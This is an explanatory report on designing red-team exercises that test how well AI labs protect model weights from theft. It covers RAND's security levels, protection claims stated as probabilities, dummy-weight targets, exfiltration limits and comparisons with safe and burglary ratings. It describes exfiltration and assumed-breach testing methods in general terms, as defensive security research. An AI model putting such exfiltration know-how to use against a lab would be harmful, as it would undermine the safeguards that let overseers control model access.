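# Designing red-team exercises to certify how well AI labs protect their model weights

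## What are weight-security levels, and what do they already say about testing?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. Anyone who has them can run the model, given suitable computers and the right program. The weights of the most capable systems, called frontier models, fill terabytes of storage. Many of the companies that build such models (AI labs) keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet. Customers' requests run on computers the lab controls, so the lab can watch for abuse, refuse a request or close an account. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model without the lab being able to do any of this.

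*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by an American non-profit research organisation, explains why model weights are worth stealing, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from labs, government and the security industry. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, data and know-how. It reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of this and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, but might be able to work that out from the weights.

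A lab cannot undo such a theft, because it has no way to recall or disable the stolen copy. It may not even notice the theft, since it still has its own copy. Once a file is public, anyone can copy it again. Thieves can also remove the safety training that a lab gave the model before release, according to Thiergart (2025) in *Security*. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that works on the highest level of protection. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model whose leak the head of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024. Defences therefore have to prevent copying, because detecting it afterwards does little good.

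### The five levels

RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to describe how well a lab is protected. It paired each level with a class of attacker, which it calls an operational capacity (OC1 to OC5). The classes differ in number of people, skill, time, money, infrastructure and existing access.

| Level | RAND's definition, in short | Who is in the matching attacker class |
|---|---|---|
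| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Can likely thwart most opportunistic efforts by professionals | Individual professionals, and capable groups on untargeted or low-priority work |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
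| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies at their ordinary work |
| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the top institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

These definitions depend on the word "likely", but RAND attaches no number to it. One reader could take it to mean that six attacks in ten fail and another that nineteen in twenty do, so they could disagree about whether the same evidence is enough. The definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 also cover only "most" of the relevant attempts. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, since a system qualifies if someone could plausibly claim that it stops most of them.

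RAND used probabilities to build the levels. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights and, with its experts, scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each one. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. As a starting rule, RAND put each security measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it protects against. Bribery scores 1 for the two weakest classes and 4 (60 to 80 percent) for the third, so a full programme against insider threats starts at SL3.

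These scores are rough averages of expert opinion, not the result of a strict formula, and they assume that the victim is an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. They help explain why a measure sits at one level and not another. They don't supply the missing definition of "likely", because RAND does not estimate the chance that the same briber would succeed against a lab that has put all of SL3 in place.

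For each definition, RAND gives a benchmark, which lists the measures it estimates a system needs at minimum to meet the goal. The lists are cumulative. At SL1, the lab encrypts the weights and requires a second proof of identity at login. At SL3, even authorised staff can work with the weights only through restricted interfaces or on an isolated network. At SL5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network or inside purpose-built tamper-resistant hardware.

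So "SL3" can mean either a goal (this class of attacker will probably fail) or a list of measures that are in place. A lab may reach the goal with measures that aren't on the list, which RAND accepts. It may also complete the list and still miss the goal, as in RAND's example of a system with otherwise comprehensive security and one additional, less secure copy of the weights.

### Checklists, audits, penetration tests and red-team exercises

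There are several ways to check whether a lab is as secure as it says, and they produce different kinds of evidence. For example, the SL2 benchmark requires that weights stay on servers and never sit on a laptop. On a checklist of controls, the lab states that it has such a rule. An auditor looks for proof by reading the policy, sampling the storage records and questioning the administrators. A penetration test is an authorised search for exploitable flaws in a defined system, so the testers would probe the storage servers and report the weaknesses they found. In a red-team exercise, the testers receive a goal, in this case to get a copy of the weights, and pursue it as a real adversary would. They may never touch the storage servers if a researcher's forgotten backup offers an easier way to get the weights.

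Checklists and audits can show that a lab took certain measures, but not whether those measures together would stop an attacker. For example, RAND's catalogue of real attacks includes the breach of LastPass, a password-storage company, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. A penetration test of the company's servers alone would have missed that computer because it was outside the system being tested, but testers told to reach the password vault would have had a reason to examine it. The 38 attack methods RAND lists fall into nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. Strength in one category does not compensate for a gap in another, because in most cases an attacker needs only one method to work.

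*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by authors from RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations, says experience in aviation, nuclear regulation and ordinary cybersecurity shows that written standards alone do not prevent failures. It gives the example of the American nuclear regulator, which moved away from inspecting for compliance and towards inspecting for risk after the accident at Three Mile Island.

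A test attack shows only whether that attack succeeds. If the testers fail, the defence may be strong, or they may have lacked time or skill. The attack also provides no evidence about controls the testers never encountered, and an audit is better for assessing those. The two methods complement each other, and RAND's benchmarks include some of each.

### What RAND asks of testing at each level

At SL1 RAND asks for very little: the lab's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year.

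SL2 is the first level to involve outside testers. An accredited third-party organisation must review the system and run a penetration test before the lab may consider it secure, though RAND does not specify the accreditation. The lab also pays outsiders who report flaws (a bug bounty) and sends its own staff fake phishing messages to see who falls for them. RAND calls the testing at this level relatively basic. It also warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks for an SL2 system but leaves them out of the SL2 threat model, so a clean test is no evidence that the system would withstand a disgruntled employee.

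The fullest description of an attack exercise comes at SL3. The lab's security team runs penetration tests continuously, with special attention to the interface through which staff use the weights, and the buildings undergo penetration tests too. On top of this RAND puts "advanced red-teaming" by an elite external team, and it lists the conditions:

- The testers can effectively simulate an actor with the relevant capabilities. Typically some of them have worked in places such as Google's Project Zero, a group that hunts for unknown software flaws, and they have a record of finding and exploiting such flaws.
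- They receive substantial funding, enough for complicated attacks.
- They see the system's design and code.
- They hold employee credentials, so that they can test what an insider could do.
- They can ask for any further access or information that lets them test another part of the system.

RAND justifies giving testers this help by reasoning that, from SL3 upwards, a lab must assume attackers have unexpected advantages. They may work at the lab, know of flaws that nobody else does, or have studied the system for longer than its developers. A criminal group can spend months learning how a lab works. Giving testers the design makes up for some of the time they lack, and giving them an account (an assumed-breach start) lets them test what lies behind the login without first stealing a password.

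At SL4, a team also attacks the physical protection around the machines that hold the weights, which goes further than the building tests at SL3. The external testers must now have a proven track record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. RAND adds two tests that start inside the protected setup. In the automated test, the lab installs software that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. In the manual test, people start at the server that holds the weights and look for creative ways to get information out. Because both tests assume the attacker is already inside, they are useful for judging the last barrier separately from the rest, and they cost less than a full attack from outside.

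For red-teaming, SL5 adds only a standing team of top specialists who search for unknown flaws that might matter to the system. The levels are cumulative, so SL5 also includes the exercises from SL3 and SL4. But SL4 assumes an attack that is routine work for a state agency, while SL5 assumes one that is the agency's highest priority, and RAND describes no new exercise to simulate the stronger attack.

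### What the levels leave out

This description of the SL3 exercise leaves out details that a lab would want before commissioning one. RAND gives no budget for the testers, no length for the exercise, no number of trials and no pass mark. A two-week engagement and a two-year one could both claim to have "substantial funding". It is also unclear whether one attempt is enough or several teams should try, and whether the lab passes if a team gets halfway to the weights before running out of time. RAND does put figures on the attackers' money and time, but it doesn't turn them into a budget and schedule for the testers.

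The gap stands out because RAND gives specific numbers elsewhere, which an auditor could check, while nobody could check "substantial". Under its SL3 measures, personal devices install critical security updates within two days. In one suggested arrangement, a server on which researchers run their own code against the weights sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. The security team has at least two dozen members or 5 percent of the lab's headcount, whichever is larger. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network.

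The closest thing to a pass mark is a rule about independent security layers, which are defences that should each hold even if all the others have failed. From SL3 upwards, reviewers test each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the whole system counts as failing. The rule defines failure but doesn't specify how hard or how often testers must try to break a layer before anyone may call it sound.

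These omissions are deliberate. RAND states that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and that they should inform security teams' decisions without superseding them. It borrows measures from several official schemes but omits the assessment each time. At SL3, it points to the requirements of an American defence-contractor certification but disclaims any compliance process. At SL4, it calls for the controls of FedRAMP High, a federal cloud-security programme, but not necessarily the certificate. At SL5, protection should equal that for top-secret intelligence, but the government need not accredit it.

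The experts' disagreements are another reason for caution. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details of SL3. Their disagreement about the two highest levels was more fundamental. Some held that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Until that dispute is settled, a completed SL4 checklist will persuade only people who already thought the list was sufficient. Results from attacks could persuade people on both sides, which is the best argument for specifying the attacks properly.

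Two years later, in July 2026, Gekker and colleagues wrote that organisations and regulators still lacked practical ways to verify compliance with AI security standards, including RAND's levels. They found no consensus on what to test and no reliable tools for testing many AI-specific attacks. More than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society helped set their priorities. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance.

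Some of the authors have a financial interest in that ranking. Irregular sells red-teaming and security assessments to labs and governments, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge the company's market. Dan Lahav, one of Irregular's founders, also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, when the company was called Pattern Labs. RAND had independent reviewers check the agenda for bias, but the ranking still deserves somewhat less weight. The statement that no accepted method of verification exists is more reliable, because a rival could refute it by producing one.

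### What the labs claim

Google DeepMind comes closest to using RAND's scale directly. Its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, recommends a security level from SL2 to SL4 for each capability threshold. For a model that could give meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it recommends protection "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". DeepMind reasons that a leak could do great damage, but that automated cyber-defence and social adaptation would probably reduce the damage, so the burden a higher level would place on innovation is not justified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) welcomes DeepMind's decision to give reasons but calls the phrase "generally aligned" vague.

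In a footnote to the framework, which the same paper quotes, DeepMind explains that it means the goals and principles of RAND's levels, not the benchmarks. The testing requirements are in the benchmarks, so on this wording DeepMind can align itself with SL2 without promising the accredited penetration test, or with SL3 without promising the elite external team. It does adopt the goal that a given class of attacker will probably fail, but a list of controls cannot confirm that the goal has been met. A recommended level is also a target and does not show that the lab has reached it.

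Anthropic uses its own scale. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it replaced in February 2026 contained an "ASL-3 Security Standard", which was supposed to protect the weights against most attackers. The company says it implemented this standard. The phrase "most attackers" is about as open to interpretation as RAND's "likely".

There are only outside estimates of which level labs have reached. In May 2025 Thiergart judged that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. She said this was her own impression and that the information is not public. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. In a follow-up report on protecting research insights instead of weights, RAND notes that the measures at the lower levels resemble industry practice that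 most frontier developers "might already be implementing". These estimates are reasonably consistent, and a year of progress would explain the difference between the first two. But because they aren't based on an agreed test, they are informed guesses about which controls labs have and should not be treated as measurements of what labs can withstand.

It matters whether the guess of SL3 is right. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 is the appropriate level for current models, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them. If so, a lab that has the SL3 controls on paper but would still lose its weights to a criminal gang is not secure enough for the models it has today.

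A test confined to a lab's own systems could easily miss an attack that goes through a third party's legitimate access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach of this kind at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used Mythos Preview, a model on limited release, through access the company had given to a contractor. Unauthorised use of a model is a far smaller loss than copying its weights, since the company can shut off the access.

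SL5 remains a plan. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching it was not yet possible, and the SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is a first draft of the requirements. Its specifications are additions to NIST SP 800-53, the American government's catalogue of security controls, so the draft is again mainly a list of measures. The secure buildings would follow rules that the government uses for its own intelligence facilities, but the draft names the lab's chief security officer or site security manager as the accrediting authority, so the lab would approve its own premises.

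## What exactly should an exercise be asked to show?

If testers steal the weights from a lab that says it has reached SL3, the lab can answer that SL3 only promises to "likely" thwart such attacks and that this one was an exception. If the testers fail, nobody can say how much their failure proves. To get a result that counts for or against the lab, whoever commissions the exercise has to replace the level with a protection claim, a statement that a given class of attacker succeeds with at most a stated probability within a stated time. A complete claim has five parts:

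| Part | Example for SL3 | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker class | One operation of class OC3 | Whether the testers were strong enough |
| Period | Up to one year of work | Whether a more patient attacker would have got further |
| Event | A usable copy of the weights leaves the lab's control | Whether getting halfway counts |
| Highest tolerated probability | 10 percent | How many successful attacks are too many |
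| Confidence required | 95 percent | How much testing is enough |

RAND does not state its levels in this form, and the numbers are only illustrative. The last two rows are easy to confuse. The tolerated probability is the highest chance of a successful theft that a lab can have and still meet the standard, and the confidence is how strongly the evidence must support the claim that the lab is within that limit. A lab that would lose its weights to one operation in five still has about an even chance of stopping three red teams in a row, so three failed attacks are weak evidence that a lab is more secure than that.

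An exercise should also specify the attacker class carefully, because RAND's classes describe operations rather than organisations. "Secure against one OC4 operation" can be tested, but "secure against China" is too vague because the same state runs both OC4 and OC5 operations. "Top priority" needs a definition too. In one online discussion of AI security, a participant wrote of a top-priority Chinese effort, meaning one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year, but another took it to mean one of the Chinese state's three main goals of any kind.

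A single class, such as OC3, can also contain very different attackers. RAND scored each attack method by the class member who is best at it, and a protection claim should be based on the same rule. An average over the class could make a lab look well protected because several gangs nearly always fail, even if an employee nearly always succeeds.

### How much "likely thwart" leaves open

On the loosest reading, "likely" means that more than half of all attacks fail. A stricter reading could start from RAND's 20 percent threshold. RAND asks for a security measure against an attack method if the method's chance of success is above that level. But RAND counts a method as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker then needs other methods to get them out. A lab could therefore adopt the 20 percent as a convention, but it couldn't present it as RAND's definition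 of "likely".

The participant in the online discussion read SL5 as meaning that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two years. This reading has the advantage of including a period, and unlike the official wording, it gives a number that people can dispute. If the risk is the same in both years, the chance of theft is about 5 to 11 percent a year. The other participant replied that nobody could expect to protect a file that is in use against such an effort for two years.

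That wording also varies. In the abstract of the May 2026 version of their standard, Thiergart and colleagues drop the "most" from RAND's definition of SL5 and describe a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's page about the project, describes security "capable of withstanding operations from the most capable nation-state actors", without a hedge. Suppose five teams simulate a top-priority operation and one gets the weights. The lab could still claim SL5 in RAND's sense, since most attacks failed, but would struggle to do so in the Task Force's sense.

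The ambiguities of "most" and "likely" in the definition of SL4 also compound. If "most" means 60 percent of operations and "likely" means that 80 percent of attempts in that group fail, the definition sets no limit on the other 40 percent, so a lab could satisfy it and still lose its weights to as many as 52 percent of all operations. If both words mean 90 percent, the figure is 19 percent. Setting a single tolerated probability of success for any operation in the class removes the ambiguity.

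### One operation or a whole year

A lab that survives one attack may face another the next month. RAND's scores are for a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher with many attempts. If operations are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten operations that each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the lab has about a 65 percent chance of losing its weights.

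| Chance that one operation succeeds | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Almost certain |
| 10% | 65% | Almost certain |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The column for 100 operations matters because RAND says the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out standard operations more than 100 times a year. It also cites a press report that American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011. These totals cover all of a country's targets, and nobody publishes how many are aimed at a particular AI lab. If three were aimed at one lab and each had a 10 percent chance of success, the lab would have a 27 percent chance of losing its weights that year. A lab that expected 100 attempts and wanted to keep the yearly risk at 10 percent would have to hold each attempt's chance of success to about 0.1 percent, which is too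 low for any realistic number of trials to demonstrate.

The independence assumption can also be badly wrong. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the lab has a flaw every attacker would find, and there is no other way in. One operation then has a 10 percent chance of success, and so does a series of ten, because either all of them find the flaw or none does. Attackers who learn from failed attempts raise the risk, since the tenth operation may be much better than the first. Defenders also learn from the attempts if they notice them.

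For these reasons an exercise should test the chance that one operation succeeds. Estimating the yearly risk also requires an estimate of how many operations to expect, which is a matter for intelligence agencies because no red team can measure it. A certificate that gives only a yearly figure hides that estimate. The exception is when one attacker's single operation lasts the whole period, as in the two-year reading of SL5, because the chance that the operation succeeds is then the same as the risk over the period.

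### What counts as a theft

Copying all the weights would seem to count as success for the testers, but an attacker may not need the whole file. RAND advises labs to assume that a thief would take a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, because such copies still perform decently. It adds that many models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which separate parts handle different inputs, so a thief who got perhaps 25 percent of such a model might still gain dangerous capabilities. RAND says it is unclear whether 1 percent of the weights is useful enough to need protection, and that this assessment may change.

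Together, these reductions can cut what a thief must take to about 6 percent of the original file. A model that fills one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) at 16 bits per weight shrinks to 250 gigabytes at 4 bits, and a quarter of that is about 63 gigabytes. For SL4, RAND suggests a hardware limit on all data leaving the protected setup, for example 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. If the lab bases the limit on the original file, 50 gigabytes can leave each year and the thief needs only 15 months. If it uses the 4-bit size, the thief needs five years. RAND recommends using the 4-bit size and adding a large safety margin, so that the lab treats the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are.

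An exercise that counts only a complete, full-precision copy would therefore miss thefts that matter. On RAND's figures, a sensible threshold lies somewhere between 1 and 6 percent of the original file, and the lab and the testers have to agree on it before the first attack. The definition should settle some other cases too:

- **Encrypted copies.** An encrypted file is useless without its key. But an attacker can take the file first and steal the key months later, so it should count as a theft if the testers obtain both within the period.
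- **Missing architecture.** The testers shouldn't also have to steal the model's architecture, which RAND considers harder to protect than the weights.
- **Copying through questions.** An attacker can try to calculate weights from a model's answers, or train an imitation on them. Researchers have recovered one part of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access, according to RAND, but experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a full set of weights this way. A lab can test these attacks separately, but then the claim must say that it excludes them.

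An attack fails if the defenders notice it and cut the connection before the testers reach the threshold. Noticing the theft after that point doesn't change the result, because the lab can't get the data back. Partial copies can also add up. An attacker who is cut off three times after taking a different 2 percent of the file each time ends up with 6 percent. Testers should therefore be allowed to try again within the period, with everything they have already taken counting towards the total.

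For an attack to count as stopped, the defenders also have to stop it themselves. If the control team, the few people who know about the exercise and supervise it, halts an attack for safety reasons, no one learns whether the lab would have stopped it. Such a trial has no result, and counting it as a failed attack would overstate the evidence that the lab is secure.

### Dummy weights as the target

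No lab will let testers take its real weights off site. The exercise can instead use dummy weights, a file with the same size and protection as the real ones but without their value. The size matters because RAND expects the large size of frontier models to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A small text file planted next to the weights would prove that the testers had reached them, but they could send it out in seconds without triggering the alarms that a terabyte would.

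RAND's SL3 measures include a different use of fake weights, as a trap. The lab can leave a fake copy on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, so that any contact with the file sets off an alert. RAND acknowledges that many experts consider such traps ineffective. Dummy weights for an exercise must instead have the same protections and alarms as the real weights. If they are easier to reach, the testers will win too often, and if they have extra alarms, the testers will lose too often.

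Where the dummy file is stored is a bigger problem. RAND lists five environments in which a lab has to protect its models: training, research, internal use, service to customers and installation at another organisation. A dummy file in an archive tests only the archive's security, but the real weights are also in the memory of machines that answer customers' requests. The lab could load a full-size model with random weights onto some of those machines and run it as if it were real. This would use computing power, and the testers might recognise the dummy from its nonsensical answers, but it would expose the dummy weights to many of the same attacks as the real ones.

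Testers may still reach the real weights first. They could prove this harmlessly, for example by reading a marker that the control team has placed beside the file, and then try to extract dummy weights from the same place. Reaching the file doesn't show that they can remove it, because a strict limit on outgoing data might stop them.

### One system on one date

A result applies to the system as it was when the testers attacked it. Labs change their systems constantly, if only to install security updates. A protection claim should therefore describe what was tested in enough detail for someone to notice a relevant change. The description should cover every location that holds the weights, the software and hardware around them, the suppliers with access, and the number of people who can use each interface. RAND's suggestions for SL3 include limits of this kind, such as having no more than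 20 people who can copy the weights.

RAND already recommends that labs at SL3 and above keep a "gold image", a read-only reference copy of the software that protects the weights, and frequently compare the running systems with it. If the lab saved the gold image from the exercise, an auditor could later see how much the software had changed. Routine updates might need only a review, while a new data centre or a new way for researchers to use the weights would call for new attacks.

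Even a system that never changes gets weaker as people discover flaws in it. RAND counts 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years in OpenSSL, a heavily examined program that many servers use to encrypt their connections. RAND's scores are estimates of what was feasible in 2024, and better AI attackers would make any result outdated sooner. The claim an exercise tests therefore needs an expiry date as well as a description of the system.

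### From a tested probability to an estimate of risk

The tolerated probability should depend on the harm a theft would do and on how many attackers will try. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks the risk from misuse of AI into four factors that are multiplied together: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The paper is about the harm people do with AI, and it uses "red-teaming" to mean tests of a model's behaviour. But the same multiplication works for weight theft, and an exercise would supply the probability that an attempt succeeds.

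Suppose five groups each make two attempts a year, each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and a theft does $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is one theft, or $10 billion, per year. This is consistent with the 65 percent chance of at least one theft, since some years would have several. If society would accept an expected loss of $100 million a year, each attempt could have at most a 0.1 percent chance of success. The calculation probably overstates the loss from repeated thefts, because a second thief adds little harm if the first has already published the weights. Even so, a 10 percent chance might be acceptable for one model and reckless for another, depending on how much damage a theft would do.

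Aviation sets its limits this way. Murray and colleagues recount that American rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues also argue that numbers are easier to correct than words. If a model predicts ten times more damage and none appears, someone can find the mistake, but a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

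In a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They take their attackers from RAND's classes, and the scenario closest to weight theft is an OC5 espionage operation that copies data out. They divide each attack into steps that either succeed or fail, and the attacker must succeed at all of them. The model can't represent a partly successful copy, which they accept as a simplification. For now, they advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

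Their study also suggests that even a perfect exercise would leave the estimate of yearly risk nearly as uncertain as before. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change the factors in one scenario, and they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attempts has no upper limit. Still, an exercise would improve only the estimate of the probability of success, which the experts already disagreed about least.

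Some people doubt that such probabilities mean anything. Attackers, unlike aircraft parts, can study the safety rules and look for a way around them, so a past success rate may be a poor guide to the next attempt. The historical record is also incomplete. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. RAND also assumes that attackers have methods its experts don't know about. The sceptic in the online discussion objected to formal security levels in general, because they tend to equate security with enforcing a policy, and it may be impossible to write a perfect policy.

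One small test, however, suggests that the numbers aren't arbitrary to someone who knows the field. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert for review, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. Only one expert took part, and the test shows only that he could spot wrong values, not that the other nine were right.

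The objections are strongest for OC4 and OC5, where RAND's experts disagreed most about what attackers can do, so a probability for a criminal gang has a firmer basis than one for an intelligence agency. In both cases the exercise measures how often a given team of testers succeeds under a given set of rules, and someone has to judge how those testers compare with the real attackers. If the testers are weaker, their failures are little evidence that the weights are secure, but their successes still show that the weights can be stolen. For example, if the testers had a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights in each trial, they would succeed at least twice in three trials less than 3 percent of the time. Two successes would therefore suggest that their chance is higher than 10 percent, and stronger attackers would succeed more often.

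## How do other fields tie a security rating to a specified attacker?

A protection claim applies to a class of attacker, and testing it requires testers with definite limits that represent that class. Makers of safes and security doors have dealt with this problem for almost a century. How long their products hold out depends on whether the burglar brings a screwdriver or a cutting torch, so the standards specify the burglar's equipment, sometimes down to the length of the crowbar. Certifiers of computer products and the American nuclear regulator also specify their attackers, in two quite different ways.

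### Burglars with a fixed tool kit

The simplest scheme is a British standard, BRE Global's *Loss Prevention Standard LPS 1175* (2020), which covers doors, shutters, fences, cabinets and similar barriers. Each product gets a rating such as C5, where the letter stands for a tool kit and how many attackers there are, and the number is how many minutes the product resisted them. There are eight kits and six possible times, from 1 to 20 minutes.

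| Kit | Attackers | Tools per attacker | Examples of what the kit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 kg | Knife, screwdriver, short lever, fishing line |
| B | 1 | 5 kg | Claw hammer, small bolt cutter, 3.6-volt drill |
| C | 1 | 10 kg | Axe, crowbar, gas torch |
| D | 1 | 20 kg | Sledgehammer, 12-volt grinder |
| E | 1 | 25 kg | 18-volt saws and grinder |
| F | 2 | 25 kg | 36-volt tools, pickaxe |
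| G | 2 | 25 kg | Petrol chainsaw and grinder |
| H | 2 | 25 kg | Oxyacetylene cutter, concrete chainsaw |

Individual tools have limits too. The crowbar in kit C can be no longer than 700 millimetres and no heavier than 2.5 kilograms. Before each attack, the testers choose tools from the list up to the weight limit, so they must decide what to leave behind, as a burglar would. Compared with RAND's requirement that a red team have "substantial funding", these limits leave little room to argue afterwards about whether the attackers were strong enough.

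The testers know far more than an ordinary burglar. The manufacturer gives them drawings that show the locks, the welds and any reinforced areas, and they study these for weaknesses. They may try out ideas first, but must then use the methods they expect to work fastest. They attack as many times as they need to cover every part of the product. An attack on a door succeeds if they can push an oval block of 400 by 225 millimetres, which stands in for a person, through the door. The product loses its rating if a single attack succeeds within the time limit, so the rating describes the weakest point the testers found.

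The minutes in the rating are working time, the time someone spends using a tool on the product. Rests, tool changes and inspections called by the team leader don't count. A second limit covers the whole attack, including breaks, and is 20 minutes for a 5-minute rating and an hour for a 20-minute rating. Without it, testers could stop and think for as long as they liked between cuts.

American safe ratings are also based on timed attacks. UL (2009) lists classes from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6 in UL 687, a standard from the testing company UL. The letters show whether the safe resists only tools or also torches and explosives. A TL-30 safe has to resist hand tools, portable electric tools, carbide drills, cutting wheels and power saws for 30 minutes of net working time, according to AmSec's *AmVault TL-15 TL-30 High Security Safe Catalog*. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes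 a team of two testers. Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, explains that "when the tool comes off the safe, the clock stops". It adds that the testers have the blueprints, can take a safe apart before the test, and succeed if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches.

A plain TL-30 rating covers only the door and front face, while the suffix X6 means the testers attacked all six sides. A buyer who remembers only "30 minutes" may not realise that nobody tried to cut through the back. A lab's certificate could similarly mislead if it stated a level without listing the systems the testers were allowed to attack.

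### Scoring the burglary

The European standard for safes, EN 1143-1, scores an attack as well as timing it. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition, which a 2019 edition has since replaced. Each category of tools has a coefficient between 5 and 35 units per minute. The coefficient is higher for tools whose noise, smoke or fumes make it more likely that someone will notice the burglary. Each tool also has a basic value, which reflects how hard it is to obtain, carry and use. The testers then calculate:

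Resistance value = (operating time in minutes × highest coefficient used) + sum of the basic values

Suppose two testers make a large hole in eight minutes with tools whose highest coefficient is 10 and whose basic values add up to 25. The attack scores 8 × 10 + 25 = 105 units. For a hole of that size, grade II requires 80 units and grade III requires 120, so the safe cannot get more than grade II. If a cutting torch made the same hole in five minutes, with a coefficient of 15 and basic values of 40, the score would be 115. The faster attack scores higher because it is louder and its equipment is harder to bring.

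The same idea could help with weight theft, where speed and secrecy also trade off. A red team that copies data out slowly to avoid alarms may need months, while another may finish in a night but set off every alarm. If the exercise recorded only elapsed time, the faster attack would look more dangerous than it is.

EN 1143-1 also defines precisely how to time an attack. The clock starts when a tool touches the safe and stops when the contact ends, but it keeps running through interruptions that the attack can't avoid, such as freeing a stuck drill bit. One team member only keeps time and records events. A sound or light marks every start and stop so that observers can check the count. For two-handed hammers, the testers calculate the time from the number of blows, up to a limit of 250 per attack, so that fatigue doesn't affect the result.

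A red-team exercise needs equivalent rules for which days count against the testers. Days spent waiting for an employee to open a malicious message should count, because a real attacker would have to wait too, but days spent waiting for the control team's permission shouldn't, because a real attacker wouldn't need it.

### What a burglary rating proves

Even with these rules, test results depend partly on the testers' skill. The 2012 edition of EN 1143-1 acknowledges that the team's skill affects both the results and their repeatability, and EVS (2019), the Estonian publication of the newer edition, repeats the warning. To keep results consistent, EN 1143-1 recommends using accredited laboratories that run joint tests and share their experience. At UL, the same group of engineers usually tests the safes with the same tools, according to Safe and Vault Store.

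*Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), from the European industry association ESSA, compares more than 50 burglary standards, including one for security glass in which a machine swings an axe a fixed number of times. Two laboratories usually get the same result with this method. But a machine cannot adjust to what it finds, as skilled burglars do, and ESSA reports that machine testing has not gained support as a standard for complete products. Making a test more reproducible can make it less realistic, and people who design red-team exercises for AI labs will face the same trade-off.

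A pass shows that a product delays a defined attacker by at least a certain time. A burglar using the listed tools would probably take much longer. ESSA estimates that a test laboratory is usually several times faster than a burglar, because its staff attack safes regularly, study the drawings and get several tries.

A delay is only useful if someone arrives before it ends, so buyers choose a resistance time to match how quickly someone will respond to their alarm, ESSA explains. Insurers use the ratings too, and AmSec's catalogue lists an insurance class for each of its two grades of safe. A lab could also state its protection as a time, for example by claiming that a given team needs at least three months to get the weights out. This claim would be easier to test than a probability, but it would help only if the lab were likely to notice the team within those three months.

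Ratings under the older standards can mislead. UL 291, the American standard for cash machines, has two main levels, and both represent 15 minutes of resistance. But testers use a different list of tools at level 2, and ESSA estimates that a level 2 machine is at least four times as secure as a level 1 machine. The resistance time therefore means little without the list of tools. Similarly, a report that a lab "withstood a six-week red team" means little without a description of the team.

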